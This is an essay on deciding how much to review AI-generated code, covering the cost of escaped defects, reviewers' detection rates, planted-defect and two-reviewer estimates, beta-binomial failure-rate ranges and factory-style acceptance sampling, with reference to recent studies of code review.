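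Sound code can also fail the Kate Test, which mixes readability with concerns about bugs and security holes. The engineer points out that early compilers would have failed it because their code was slow, hard to read and full of unused instructions. People came to rely on compilers anyway. If only models will read and change a program, its readability may stop mattering, but the user will still care whether it has bugs and security holes.

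Passing could also be luck, since a model that fails on 10 percent of changes will produce 20 sound ones in a row about one time in eight. Once Spinney stops reading, she stops collecting evidence, and the model behind the service may change the following week.

Some developers stop reading the code for very different reasons. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that analyses the structure of shell commands. It has been in production for months and matters for security, yet he rarely reviews its code. He attributes this to properties that most projects lack, especially a narrow and detailed task, verification that goes beyond ordinary testing, and quick feedback. His confidence depends on how well he can check this one program rather than on the model's past work, which is the basis of the Kate Test. A developer who can't read Go would find it easier to follow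 Stannard's approach than Spinney's, if the service were narrow enough.

### When a review pays

Whether a review is worth doing depends on how much time an uncaught defect would take later. If a developer would need 300 minutes to trace an uncaught defect and correct the damaged records, but only 30 to repair it during review, catching it saves 270 minutes. If one change in ten has a defect, review saves an average of 0.10 × 270 = 27 minutes per change. Reading and testing take 15 minutes per change, so the net saving is 12 minutes.

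To state this generally, let p be the failure rate and r the minutes of reading and testing per change. Let f be the minutes needed to repair a defect found in review, and E the minutes that an escaped defect costs. Finally, let d be the detection rate, the share of defects present that the reviewer finds. If each failed change has one defect, skipping the review costs p × E on average. Reviewing costs r, plus p × d × f for repairs, plus p × (1 − d) × E for the defects that slip through. Subtracting one from the other shows that a review pays when

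p × d × (E − f) > r

In the example, the developer finds every defect, so d is 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the review would still be worthwhile if the developer found more than 15/27 of the defects, or about 56 percent.

The time lost to an escaped defect has the largest effect on whether a review is worthwhile. The table shows the failure rate above which a review saves time, still assuming that the review takes 15 minutes, a repair takes 30 minutes and the review catches every defect.

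| Cost of an escaped defect | Saved per change at a 10% failure rate | Review pays above a failure rate of |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 50% |
| 180 minutes | 15 minutes | 10% |
| 300 minutes | 27 minutes | 5.6% |
| 3,000 minutes | 297 minutes | 0.5% |

A script that the developer can run again belongs near the top of the table, and payment code near the bottom. The developer may therefore need to read one file closely and only glance at another, even when the same model wrote both and its failure rate is the same.

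The rule's accuracy depends on its inputs, and E is usually a guess. A few very large losses can dominate its average, and some losses, such as orders that nobody can recover, are hard to express in minutes. The rule also omits a benefit of reviewing: each review updates the user's estimate of p, so someone who stops because p looks low will not notice if it rises.

The developer can use a similar calculation to decide whether to use the model at all. Each change takes 18 minutes with the model and 45 without it. Even if every change needed a half-hour repair, the total would be 15 + 30 = 45 minutes, the same as writing it by hand. The comparison looks favorable to the model partly because the 18 minutes leave out writing the request and waiting for the answer.

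In Go, r is much larger. If the developer needed an hour to work through each change, a review would save time overall only if the failure rate were above 60/270, or 22 percent, even assuming they found every defect. Close reading could be a poor use of their time even if the Go code were somewhat worse than the Python.

### What studies of real reviews have measured

Becker and colleagues came closer than most to timing review directly, by labelling screen recordings of the developers at work in steps of about ten seconds. On 44 tasks with AI allowed, the developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or around eleven minutes of a typical two-hour task. They spent about 4 percent waiting for it.

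Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's outputs, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. The models of early 2025 would therefore have failed the Kate Test with them. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code without it.

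The participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues consider this moderate evidence and think their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time in unfamiliar code. So the developer in the example may well save more time in Go than in Python, although they are least able to judge the AI's output in Go.

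The follow-up is more favourable to AI but harder to interpret. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, starting in August 2025. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

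METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially. In the full update, METR is more cautious and calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, and I would rely on that assessment.

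Timing a task has become harder. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running and could not easily say how long the task had taken them. The developer should therefore log only the minutes they spend paying attention to the task, leaving out the time when the model is working alone.

Few studies from 2026 measure attention, and most use the time until a change is merged instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of review inside a company, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. To estimate AI's effect on output, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they took up AI tools with the change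 over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled. On the researchers' more cautious estimate, AI accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. Automatic reviews replaced much of the lost human review.

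Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They received about 9 percent more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The 20 percent includes time the request spent waiting in a queue, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 20 percent more effort.

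He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and bug fixes did not disproportionately follow AI-labelled changes. Perhaps the company had skipped reviews that would have found little. But these measures miss many defects, as the researchers acknowledge, and safer changes may have been more likely to get the label. The company was also unusually keen on AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools. It clearly lost evidence, because an approval without a comment leaves almost no record of what the reviewer saw.

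Merge times in public projects show the opposite pattern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) and one other study found that agents' pull requests merge sooner than human ones.

Across all the agents in that study, though, the difference was negligible, and the agents' changes were also smaller. The other, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), found that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. More of these requests were also being reviewed by then, so the longer times may reflect more scrutiny rather than worse code. A very short merge time often means that nobody reviewed the change. In projects that merge some work without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes.

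The elapsed time of a review can include time spent writing the code. At the financial start-up in *Who Approved This?* (2026), a pull request could be open before it was ready for review, so the wait for a first approval could include work on the change.

For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight review activities from most to least time-consuming. Running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human work to 4.91 for AI work, while writing feedback moved down. Reviewers apparently spent relatively more of their time testing when a model wrote the code, though the ranks don't show how many minutes they spent.

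*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort by counting comments and reviews instead of time, and finds that agents' work tends to split into changes that people merge at once and changes that go through repeated, failing revisions. The developer's record shows a similar split. Thirty-six changes took 15 minutes each to review and four took 45, so no change took the average of 18 minutes.

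### What else changes the cost

Suppose the developer reviews the next 40 Python changes in 12 minutes each instead of 18. The model may have improved, but the tasks may also have been smaller, the code may have been easier to read, or the developer may have become quicker or less careful.

Task size is the easiest of these to account for. The developer can record the number of lines and the kind of task for each change, then compare similar changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-labelled pull request after the new target changed 66 lines, and the median for other requests was 41, so a raw comparison of review times would have made the AI work look worse than it was.

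Presentation affects how quickly a reviewer can read work more than how much repair the work needs. AI tools at the same company gave their work more regular titles, and the researchers could classify 78 percent of AI-labelled pull requests by title, compared with 63 percent of the others. Clear titles and tidy code save a reader time whether or not the code is correct. If reviewers read faster but make as many repairs as before, better presentation or smaller tasks are more likely explanations than fewer defects.

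The developer's skill is harder to separate, because they learn the project as they review. A fair comparison between two models would alternate them over the same few weeks, so the developer's growing experience helps both about equally.

Less careful reviewing is the most dangerous cause, because it makes the record look better. Suppose the developer cuts reading and testing from 15 minutes to 5 and so finds only one of the four defects in the next 40 changes. The reviews take 200 minutes and the single repair takes 30, an average of less than 6 minutes a change, and the apparent failure rate falls to 2.5 percent. But the three missed defects later take 300 minutes each, so the true total is 1,130 minutes, compared with 720 for the slower reviews. Those defects may not have been discovered when the developer works out the average.

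If the developer reads at about the same pace and runs the same kinds of check each time, having to make fewer repairs on similar tasks is reasonable evidence that the model has improved. They don't yet have a steady routine for reviewing Go, and a slow review there would mostly reflect how little Go they know.

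## How many defects a review misses

The developer found a defect in four of 40 Python changes. That count depends on how often the model made mistakes, but also on how many of its mistakes the developer noticed. As before, p is the failure rate and d is the detection rate. If each faulty change contains one defect, the share of changes in which the reviewer finds something is

p × d

The 10 percent failure rate the developer found in Python is the true rate only if the developer caught every defect, as the calculations so far have assumed. If the developer caught half of the defects, the true rate would be 20 percent, and if the developer caught a fifth, it would be 50 percent.

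Reviewing more changes in the same way doesn't show how many defects the developer misses. In *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, Gadrich and Katriel (2017) consider an inspector who notices each defect with a fixed but unknown probability. The inspector's counts depend only on the defect rate multiplied by that probability, so more counts can't separate the two. After reviewing 1,000 Python changes, the developer would know quite precisely how often they notice defects, but not how often defects occur or what share of them they notice.

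The detection rate matters most for silent defects, because the program still runs and passes the available tests, whereas a crash is noticeable without a review. The ignored database error in the Go service is a silent defect, and the developer will probably notice it only if they know that Go functions return errors as values.

### How worse code can look better

Suppose one Go change in three is defective, perhaps because the model learned from less Go than Python, and the developer finds only a tenth of the defects. They will find defects in 1/3 × 1/10, or 3.3 percent, of the Go changes, compared with 10 percent of the Python changes. The model then appears to fail a third as often in Go as in Python, when it actually fails more than three times as often.

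Reviewing also seems to take little time, because a developer who finds no defects has nothing to repair. The table gives the averages per change if the developer spends the same 15 minutes reading and testing each Go change as each Python one, and the time for other tasks stays the same.

| | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 33% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 10% |
| Changes that look faulty | 10% | 3.3% |
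| Reading and testing | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Repairs during review | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Review cost in the log | 18 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Later cost of missed defects | 0 minutes | 90 minutes |

The 90 minutes come from the 30 percent of Go changes with defects that the review misses, at 300 minutes each. The review log doesn't include this time, and when the defects cause trouble weeks later, the developer may not connect it with any particular review. The same thing happens in any pair of fields where the detection rate falls by a larger factor than the failure rate rises.

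The rule for when a review is worth doing does not reveal the mistake, because it also uses the product p × d. In Go, a review takes 15 minutes per change and saves 0.033 × 270 = 9 minutes, so it is not worth doing. That is correct, because the review finds only a tenth of the defects. But a developer who believes that the failure rate is 3.3 percent will conclude that the code is safe to use unchecked, when they need a better way to check it.

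### Silent defects in the laboratory

Reviewers can miss most silent defects even in a language they know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. Participants had to pass automatic checks before handing in their work, but were told that these covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

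The silent defects were mistakes in ordinary logic. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a customer whose charge had been fully refunded still appeared to owe money. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. Including four more that they recognised but failed to fix would raise the rate to 45 percent. The 6 participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 16.7 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1 percent and the 7 advanced ones fixed 57.1 percent. These groups are small, and the beginners' rate amounts to about two fixes in a dozen attempts. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

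Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared across the same person's reviews. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The developer could reasonably take a second look at reviews that felt more hurried than usual.

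Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when the defect was resolved and 5.8 when it was missed. Some of the extra time must have been spent on repairs, so the gap does not show that slower reading alone would have caught more defects.

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code, and in 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks. In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to review its work. In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants misread that evidence five times. More misses therefore came from choosing an uninformative check than from misreading an informative one. The choice also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing error, but only one of 12 resolved the timetable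 error.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The paper also gives a rate of 40 percent for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the counts here add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. If it holds up, it matters for everyday reviewing, because at a failure rate of 10 percent about nine in ten defects follow a sound change.

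Learning that they had missed something seems to have helped participants more. After they saw their first-round results, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8 to 51.4 percent, although practice may explain part of the rise. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap. Developers reviewing routine work get no such feedback, so they could detect a smaller share of defects than participants did in the second round.

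### When the reviewer cannot read the language

All the participants could write at least a simple Python script, and none worked in an unfamiliar language. No published experiment appears to have measured how many defects programmers find in a language they do not know, so the detection rate of a tenth in the Go example is an assumption. The beginners' 16.7 percent is not a good substitute. An experienced Python developer would know that refunds reduce a bill and could test for that in Go without reading much code, but could easily overlook an error value that a Go beginner had learned to check.

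In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), 47 participants worked on five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Among those with an AI assistant, people with no security background were more likely to use its code unedited, especially in JavaScript, which many participants knew less well. This suggests that people check code less carefully in a less familiar language, but it doesn't show what share of defects they miss.

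Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that people need to understand a system better when they work on it with AI than when they work without it. Someone who writes a non-trivial change by hand in unfamiliar code has to understand the code first, a requirement Spinellis calls a control gate. When a model has written the change and it has passed the automatic tests, nothing forces reviewers to understand it, so they must judge for themselves whether they do. People are often bad at this. Psychologists have found that people greatly overestimate how well they understand how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work. People also tend to trust automated systems too much.

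Spinellis argues from psychology and reports no experiment of his own. Writing code by hand is also a weaker safeguard than he suggests, because a newcomer who wrote the Go service that way could ignore the same error value and the program would still compile. But they would have had to look up how Go's database functions work, and would probably have read about the error there. The laboratory results fit his view fairly well, since the less experienced participants missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

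A developer who cannot follow the Go code may ask the model to explain it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help, with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each participant judged whether ten assertions written by models correctly described what a short function did. The faults could be subtle. One assertion, for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together, skipped every pair of equal numbers, when it should only have avoided comparing a list entry with itself.

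The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of correct assertions but only 49 percent of incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and participants who saw them were more confident than those who saw no explanation, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The developer could therefore feel surer about the Go code after reading an explanation of it, without being any better at judging it. Older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, wrote the assertions, and newer ones may give more accurate explanations.

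These results also show that reviewers reject sound work, which p × d leaves out. Suppose someone judged whole changes as these programmers judged assertions, rejecting 49 percent of the faulty ones and 26 percent of the sound ones. They would reject 28 percent of all changes if one in ten were defective, and 34 percent if one in three were. The false alarms would hide most of the difference in defect rates. In Python, the developer discovers a false alarm when they try to repair the code and find nothing wrong, but in Go they might change the sound code anyway.

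Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten marketing and sales professionals who read plain-English accounts of eight data analyses by a model but could not see the code. The researchers had corrected the accounts to match the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

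Participants noticed things that were wrong more often than things that were missing. The Go service's defect is a missing check, so the developer could read an accurate description of the service and never notice that it does not mention failed writes. In a second survey, setting out the model's work in clear steps helped people notice a simple flaw. Eight of nine noticed that the model had tested a single price instead of a range, compared with five of ten before. The developer would probably do better because they are a programmer and these participants were not.

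### Measuring detection with planted defects

The developer can estimate their detection rate by reviewing code that contains known defects. They ask a colleague or another model to plant ten defects in a copy of some changes and keep a list, then review the changes as usual without seeing the list. If they find six of the ten, the estimated rate is 60 percent. The four real defects they found in 40 Python changes would then be 60 percent of the total, so the total would be 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7. That is about one defective change in six, compared with one in ten from the raw count.

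The 2.7 missed defects would take 300 minutes each, or about 800 minutes in all, which adds 20 minutes to the average Python change. The average change would then take 38 minutes instead of 18, not far below the 45 minutes the developer would need to write it by hand, although the developer's own code would have defects too.

The method assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), Mills was the first to estimate software defects this way, and Musa later objected that planted defects are much easier to find. If the developer finds 60 percent of the planted defects but only 30 percent of the real ones, the 40 changes contain about 13 defects, or about one for every three changes.

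The timetable and billing tasks show how much the estimate depends on which defects are planted. If all ten planted defects were like the billing error, which 75 percent of participants resolved, the developer's four finds would imply about five defective changes. If they were all like the timetable error, which only one in twelve resolved, four finds would imply 48 defective changes, which is impossible because there were only 40 changes. The best defects to plant are probably real ones from the project's history, especially those an earlier review missed. Someone should reinsert them into code the developer does not remember.

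Ten planted defects also give only a rough rate. Finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate from 6.7 to 5.7 or 8. A developer who knows somebody has planted defects will also read more suspiciously than usual, which makes the measured rate too high. Mixing a few planted defects into ordinary work over several weeks would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to remove them before the code goes into use.

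A colleague could plant defects in sound Go code by deleting error checks. If the developer found one in ten of the planted defects, they would know not to trust the 3.3 percent, but they could not estimate the true failure rate precisely. At that detection rate, each real defect found would represent ten, so finding one in 40 changes would imply ten defective changes, and finding two would imply 20. If they found none of the planted defects, they could not estimate the failure rate.

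### Comparing two reviewers

A developer can estimate the total number of defects without planting any if a colleague separately reviews the same 40 changes. Suppose the developer finds four defects, the colleague finds three, and two defects appear on both lists. The developer found two of the colleague's three defects, which suggests a detection rate of two-thirds. If four defects are two-thirds of the total, there are six in all.

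Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the estimate for two people reading the same proofs. Call the total M and the two detection rates d₁ and d₂. The reviewers should find about M × d₁ and M × d₂ defects, and if they work independently, both should find about M × d₁ × d₂ of the same ones. Multiplying the two separate counts and dividing by the shared count leaves M:

M ≈ 4 × 3 / 2 = 6

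Together the reviewers found five different defects. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives a formula for estimating how many both missed: (a − c)(b − c)/c, where a and b are the numbers each reviewer found and c is the number both found. Here that is 2 × 1 / 2 = 1, so about one defect is still in the code. The estimated failure rate is therefore 6 in 40, or 15 percent, close to the figure from the planted defects.

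The formula is older than Polya's note. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces it to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar. Demographers use it to estimate numbers of births, deaths and other vital events. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many of the next catch are marked. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) models the two proofreaders mathematically to work out how well the estimate performs.

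Small counts make the estimate unstable. If the reviewers had found one defect in common instead of two, the estimated total would have been 12, and if they had found three in common, it would have been 4. With none in common, the formula divides by zero. Both reviewers also have to see the same code, so the developer has to hold off on repairs until the colleague has read it.

Independence is harder to ensure. If the reviewers discuss the code or follow the same checklist, they will find too many of the same defects and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they divide the files between them, because they will then find too few of the same defects. Two language models may not be independent enough to serve as the reviewers, since Kaddour and colleagues found that models often agree on the same wrong prediction.

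Even reviewers who never speak to each other tend to find the same easy defects. Suppose there are 12 defects, and each of two reviewers has an 80 percent chance of finding each of the six easy ones and a 20 percent chance of finding each of the six hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds six and they share about four, so the formula gives about nine defects instead of 12. In the extreme case, both find every easy defect and neither finds any hard ones. Their lists then match, and the formula gives zero missed defects. Two Python developers reviewing Go could get this result if neither knew to look for ignored errors.

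In practice, the estimates do come out low. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method with professional inspectors at NASA, using requirements documents (descriptions of what a program should do) with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some substantially underestimated the number of defects. For four or more, they recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates and proposes a correction based on past experience. Neither study tested reviews of model-written code, but some defects are harder to find there too. The developer should therefore treat six as closer to a minimum than a best guess, and also the 6.7 from planted defects if those were easier to find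 than real ones.

The method rarely works when neither reviewer can read the language. If 13 of the 40 Go changes are defective and two reviewers each find a tenth of the defects, about seven times in eight they will find no defect in common, so the method will give no estimate. A colleague who reads Go well would make a shared find more likely, but the developer could then just ask that colleague to review the code.

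## Estimating a failure rate and deciding how much to keep reviewing

Even a developer who caught every defect in 40 reviews would know the model's failure rate only roughly, because luck has a large effect in such a small sample. If the true rate were 10 percent, the developer would find two or fewer faulty changes about 22 percent of the time, and six or more about 21 percent of the time.

### From a count to a range

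One standard way to handle this is to start with a spread of possible failure rates and reweight it as the reviews come in. Before the first review, the developer might treat every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call an even prior. Each faulty change then makes the higher rates more plausible, and each sound change makes the lower ones more plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of 4 faulty changes and 36 sound ones, in any given order, is

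p⁴ × (1 − p)³⁶

Weighting every possible p by this number gives a curve called a beta distribution. The method is known as a beta-binomial update, because the binomial distribution describes the count of failures. For k failures in n reviews, the average of the curve is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

which is 5/42 in the example, or about 12 percent. It is higher than 10 percent because the even prior has the same effect as two extra reviews, one faulty and one sound. The middle 95 percent of the curve runs from about 4 to 23 percent. A spreadsheet gives the two ends with BETA.INV(0.025, 5, 37) and BETA.INV(0.975, 5, 37), where 5 is the number of failures plus one and 37 is the number of sound changes plus one.

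The table shows how slowly the range narrows when one change in ten turns out to be faulty.

| Reviews | Failures | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 17% | 2% to 41% |
| 40 | 4 | 12% | 4% to 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 7% to 13% |

Many published evaluations use a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed failure rate. For 4 failures in 40, it gives a range of 0.7 to 19.3 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on thousands of simulated data sets and found that its ranges were usually too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. When there are no failures, the formula gives a range of zero width, which wrongly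 implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the beta calculation or the older Wilson interval.

Even a wide range of plausible failure rates can be enough to decide whether to keep reviewing. If an escaped defect takes 300 minutes to deal with, a review saves time on average when the failure rate is above 5.6 percent. The developer's record makes it about 92 percent likely that the true rate is higher than that, so they should keep reviewing. If an escaped defect takes 60 minutes, the threshold is 50 percent, far above the whole range, so they can stop. At 180 minutes the threshold is 10 percent, and the chance that the true rate exceeds it is only about 61 percent, so forty reviews are too few to decide confidently about those changes.

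### After 40 clean reviews

Suppose the developer had found nothing wrong in any of the 40 changes. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is roughly

3 / n

This is the rule of three, which gives an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. For 40 clean changes the limit is 7.5 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 clean changes in a row, or 75 hours of reading and testing at 15 minutes each. One defect among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

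The 7.5 percent limit covers only defects the developer would notice. If they notice 60 percent of Python defects, the limit on the true failure rate is 7.5 / 0.6 = 12.5 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 500 clean reviews. In Go, where the assumed detection rate is 10 percent, 40 clean reviews would give a limit of 75 percent. The detection rates are also estimates. If the developer actually finds only 40 percent of Python defects, the Python limit is nearly 19 percent.

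### Changes from the same session

These calculations treat each change as independent, but changes from one session often share the same instructions, files and early misunderstandings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an extreme case. Between 26 March and 10 April 2026, a bug affected Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its previous edits. Five poor changes from such a session would mostly be evidence of one fault.

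Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent reviews would be equally informative, a number called the effective sample size. If each session has m changes, and the correlation between the outcomes of two changes in the same session is ρ, then n reviews are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose the developer's 40 changes came from eight sessions of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between failures within a session. The 40 reviews then give as much information as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 40 / 2.2, or about 18, independent ones. Scaling the four failures down in the same proportion widens the 95 percent interval from 4–23 percent to about 3–32 percent. If all 40 changes had been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 16.5 percent instead of 7.5 percent. Allowing for a detection rate of 60 percent would raise it to about 27.5 percent.

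The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and four failures are too few to measure it. With no correlation, the 40 reviews would count as 40 independent reviews, and with perfect correlation they would count as only eight, one for each session. If all four faulty changes came from the same session, the developer should suspect a high correlation. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common correction for grouped data also gives ranges that are too narrow in small samples, so the figure of 18 is only a rough guide.

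The formula also implies that, when time is short, spreading reviews over more sessions gives a better estimate. Reading one change from each of the eight sessions would be worth eight independent reviews, and reading the other 32 would add only about ten more. Forty reviews spread over 20 sessions, two from each, would be worth about 31. Spreading reviews out helps only with the estimate, because any defects in the unread changes are still there.

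### Counting serious defects separately

If none of the four Python defects could have lost data or charged a customer wrongly, the developer has found no serious defects in 40 changes. The upper limit on their rate is then 7.5 percent, even before allowing for sessions and detection. If one change in 100 has a serious defect, about two in three sets of 40 changes will contain none. Yet if each serious defect takes up 3,000 minutes, the average is 30 minutes per change, the same as for a 300-minute defect in one change out of ten. A single failure rate can therefore leave out half of the expected time lost to defects.

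Industrial inspectors count defects separately by severity for this reason. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines a critical defect as one likely to endanger people or to prevent a major item, such as a ship or an aircraft, from performing its function. A major defect is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable, and a minor one is not. Inspectors apply the standard's rules to each class independently, so a run of deliveries with few minor defects does not justify checking less carefully for critical ones.

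Sampling may be the wrong approach for the worst defects. A guide in BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1996) states that some kinds of defect are so important that inspectors have to examine every item, unless the test would destroy it. The developer could likewise closely check every change that handles payments or deletes records, however reliable the model has been.

### How factories adjust inspection

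A factory that buys thousands of parts seldom checks them all. Under acceptance sampling, inspectors examine a random sample from each lot (a batch made under essentially the same conditions) and accept or reject the whole lot based on how many defective items they find. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a sampling scheme as a set of three plans, normal, tightened and reduced, with rules for switching between them. Tightened plans usually allow fewer defective items, and reduced plans use smaller samples.

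Inspection starts at the normal level. The Department of Defense set these rules for changing it:

| Current level | New level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened | Stop | Inspectors reject a total of five lots at this level |
| Normal | Reduced | Inspectors accept ten lots in a row with few defective items, production is steady, and less inspection is desirable |
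| Reduced | Normal | Inspectors reject one lot or get a borderline result, production becomes irregular, or other conditions call for it |

After a stop, the supplier has to correct the problem before inspection resumes at the tightened level. The rules deliberately require at least ten good lots before reduced inspection can begin, but end it after a single bad one.

The Department of Defense cancelled its standard in 1995, but the current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), still uses the approach. A chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows that the ISO rules are nearly the same as the cancelled ones, except that a supplier needs a running score of at least 30 to earn reduced inspection. The 2026 edition adds a procedure for skipping randomly chosen lots when quality is consistently good.

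The developer could treat each session of five changes as a lot. At the normal level, they would review all five and reject the session if two or more were faulty. They would then recheck every change in the rejected session as well as fix the defects they had found. At the tightened level, they would kethe same limit but review more thoroughly, for instance by writing extra tests or asking a colleague to read the code too. At the reduced level, they would read two randomly chosen changes per session and run the tests on the rest, returning to the normal level after any defect. If they rejected five sessions at the tightened level, they would stop giving the model that kind of task until they had made a change, such as revising the instructions or the size of the tasks.

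With a failure rate of 10 percent and perfect detection, the developer would reject about 8 percent of sessions. They would have about a 6 percent chance of rejecting two sessions within five, which would move them to tightened inspection on a false alarm. If the failure rate rose to 30 percent, they would reject 47 percent of sessions and have about a 78 percent chance of moving to tightened inspection within five sessions. These figures assume that changes in a session fail independently. If defects cluster, false alarms will be more common. The developer's eight sessions are too few for reduced inspection, even if they had accepted them all.

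### Where the comparison with factories fails

Acceptance sampling works partly by putting pressure on the supplier. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition, states that its purpose is to make suppliers maintain quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of having batches rejected. Rejecting a session puts no such pressure on a model, so the developer has to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

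The standards also assume a stable source. ISO intends its rules for one producer using one production process, and tells inspectors to apply them separately to each process. The developer asks for something different each time, unlike a factory making many copies of the same part. BSI warns that when a buyer mixes goods from several sources, excellent goods from one can hide marginal goods from another. A long run of easy database changes could likewise hide poor work on payments, so the developer could at least keep separate records for routine database code and for more unusual work.

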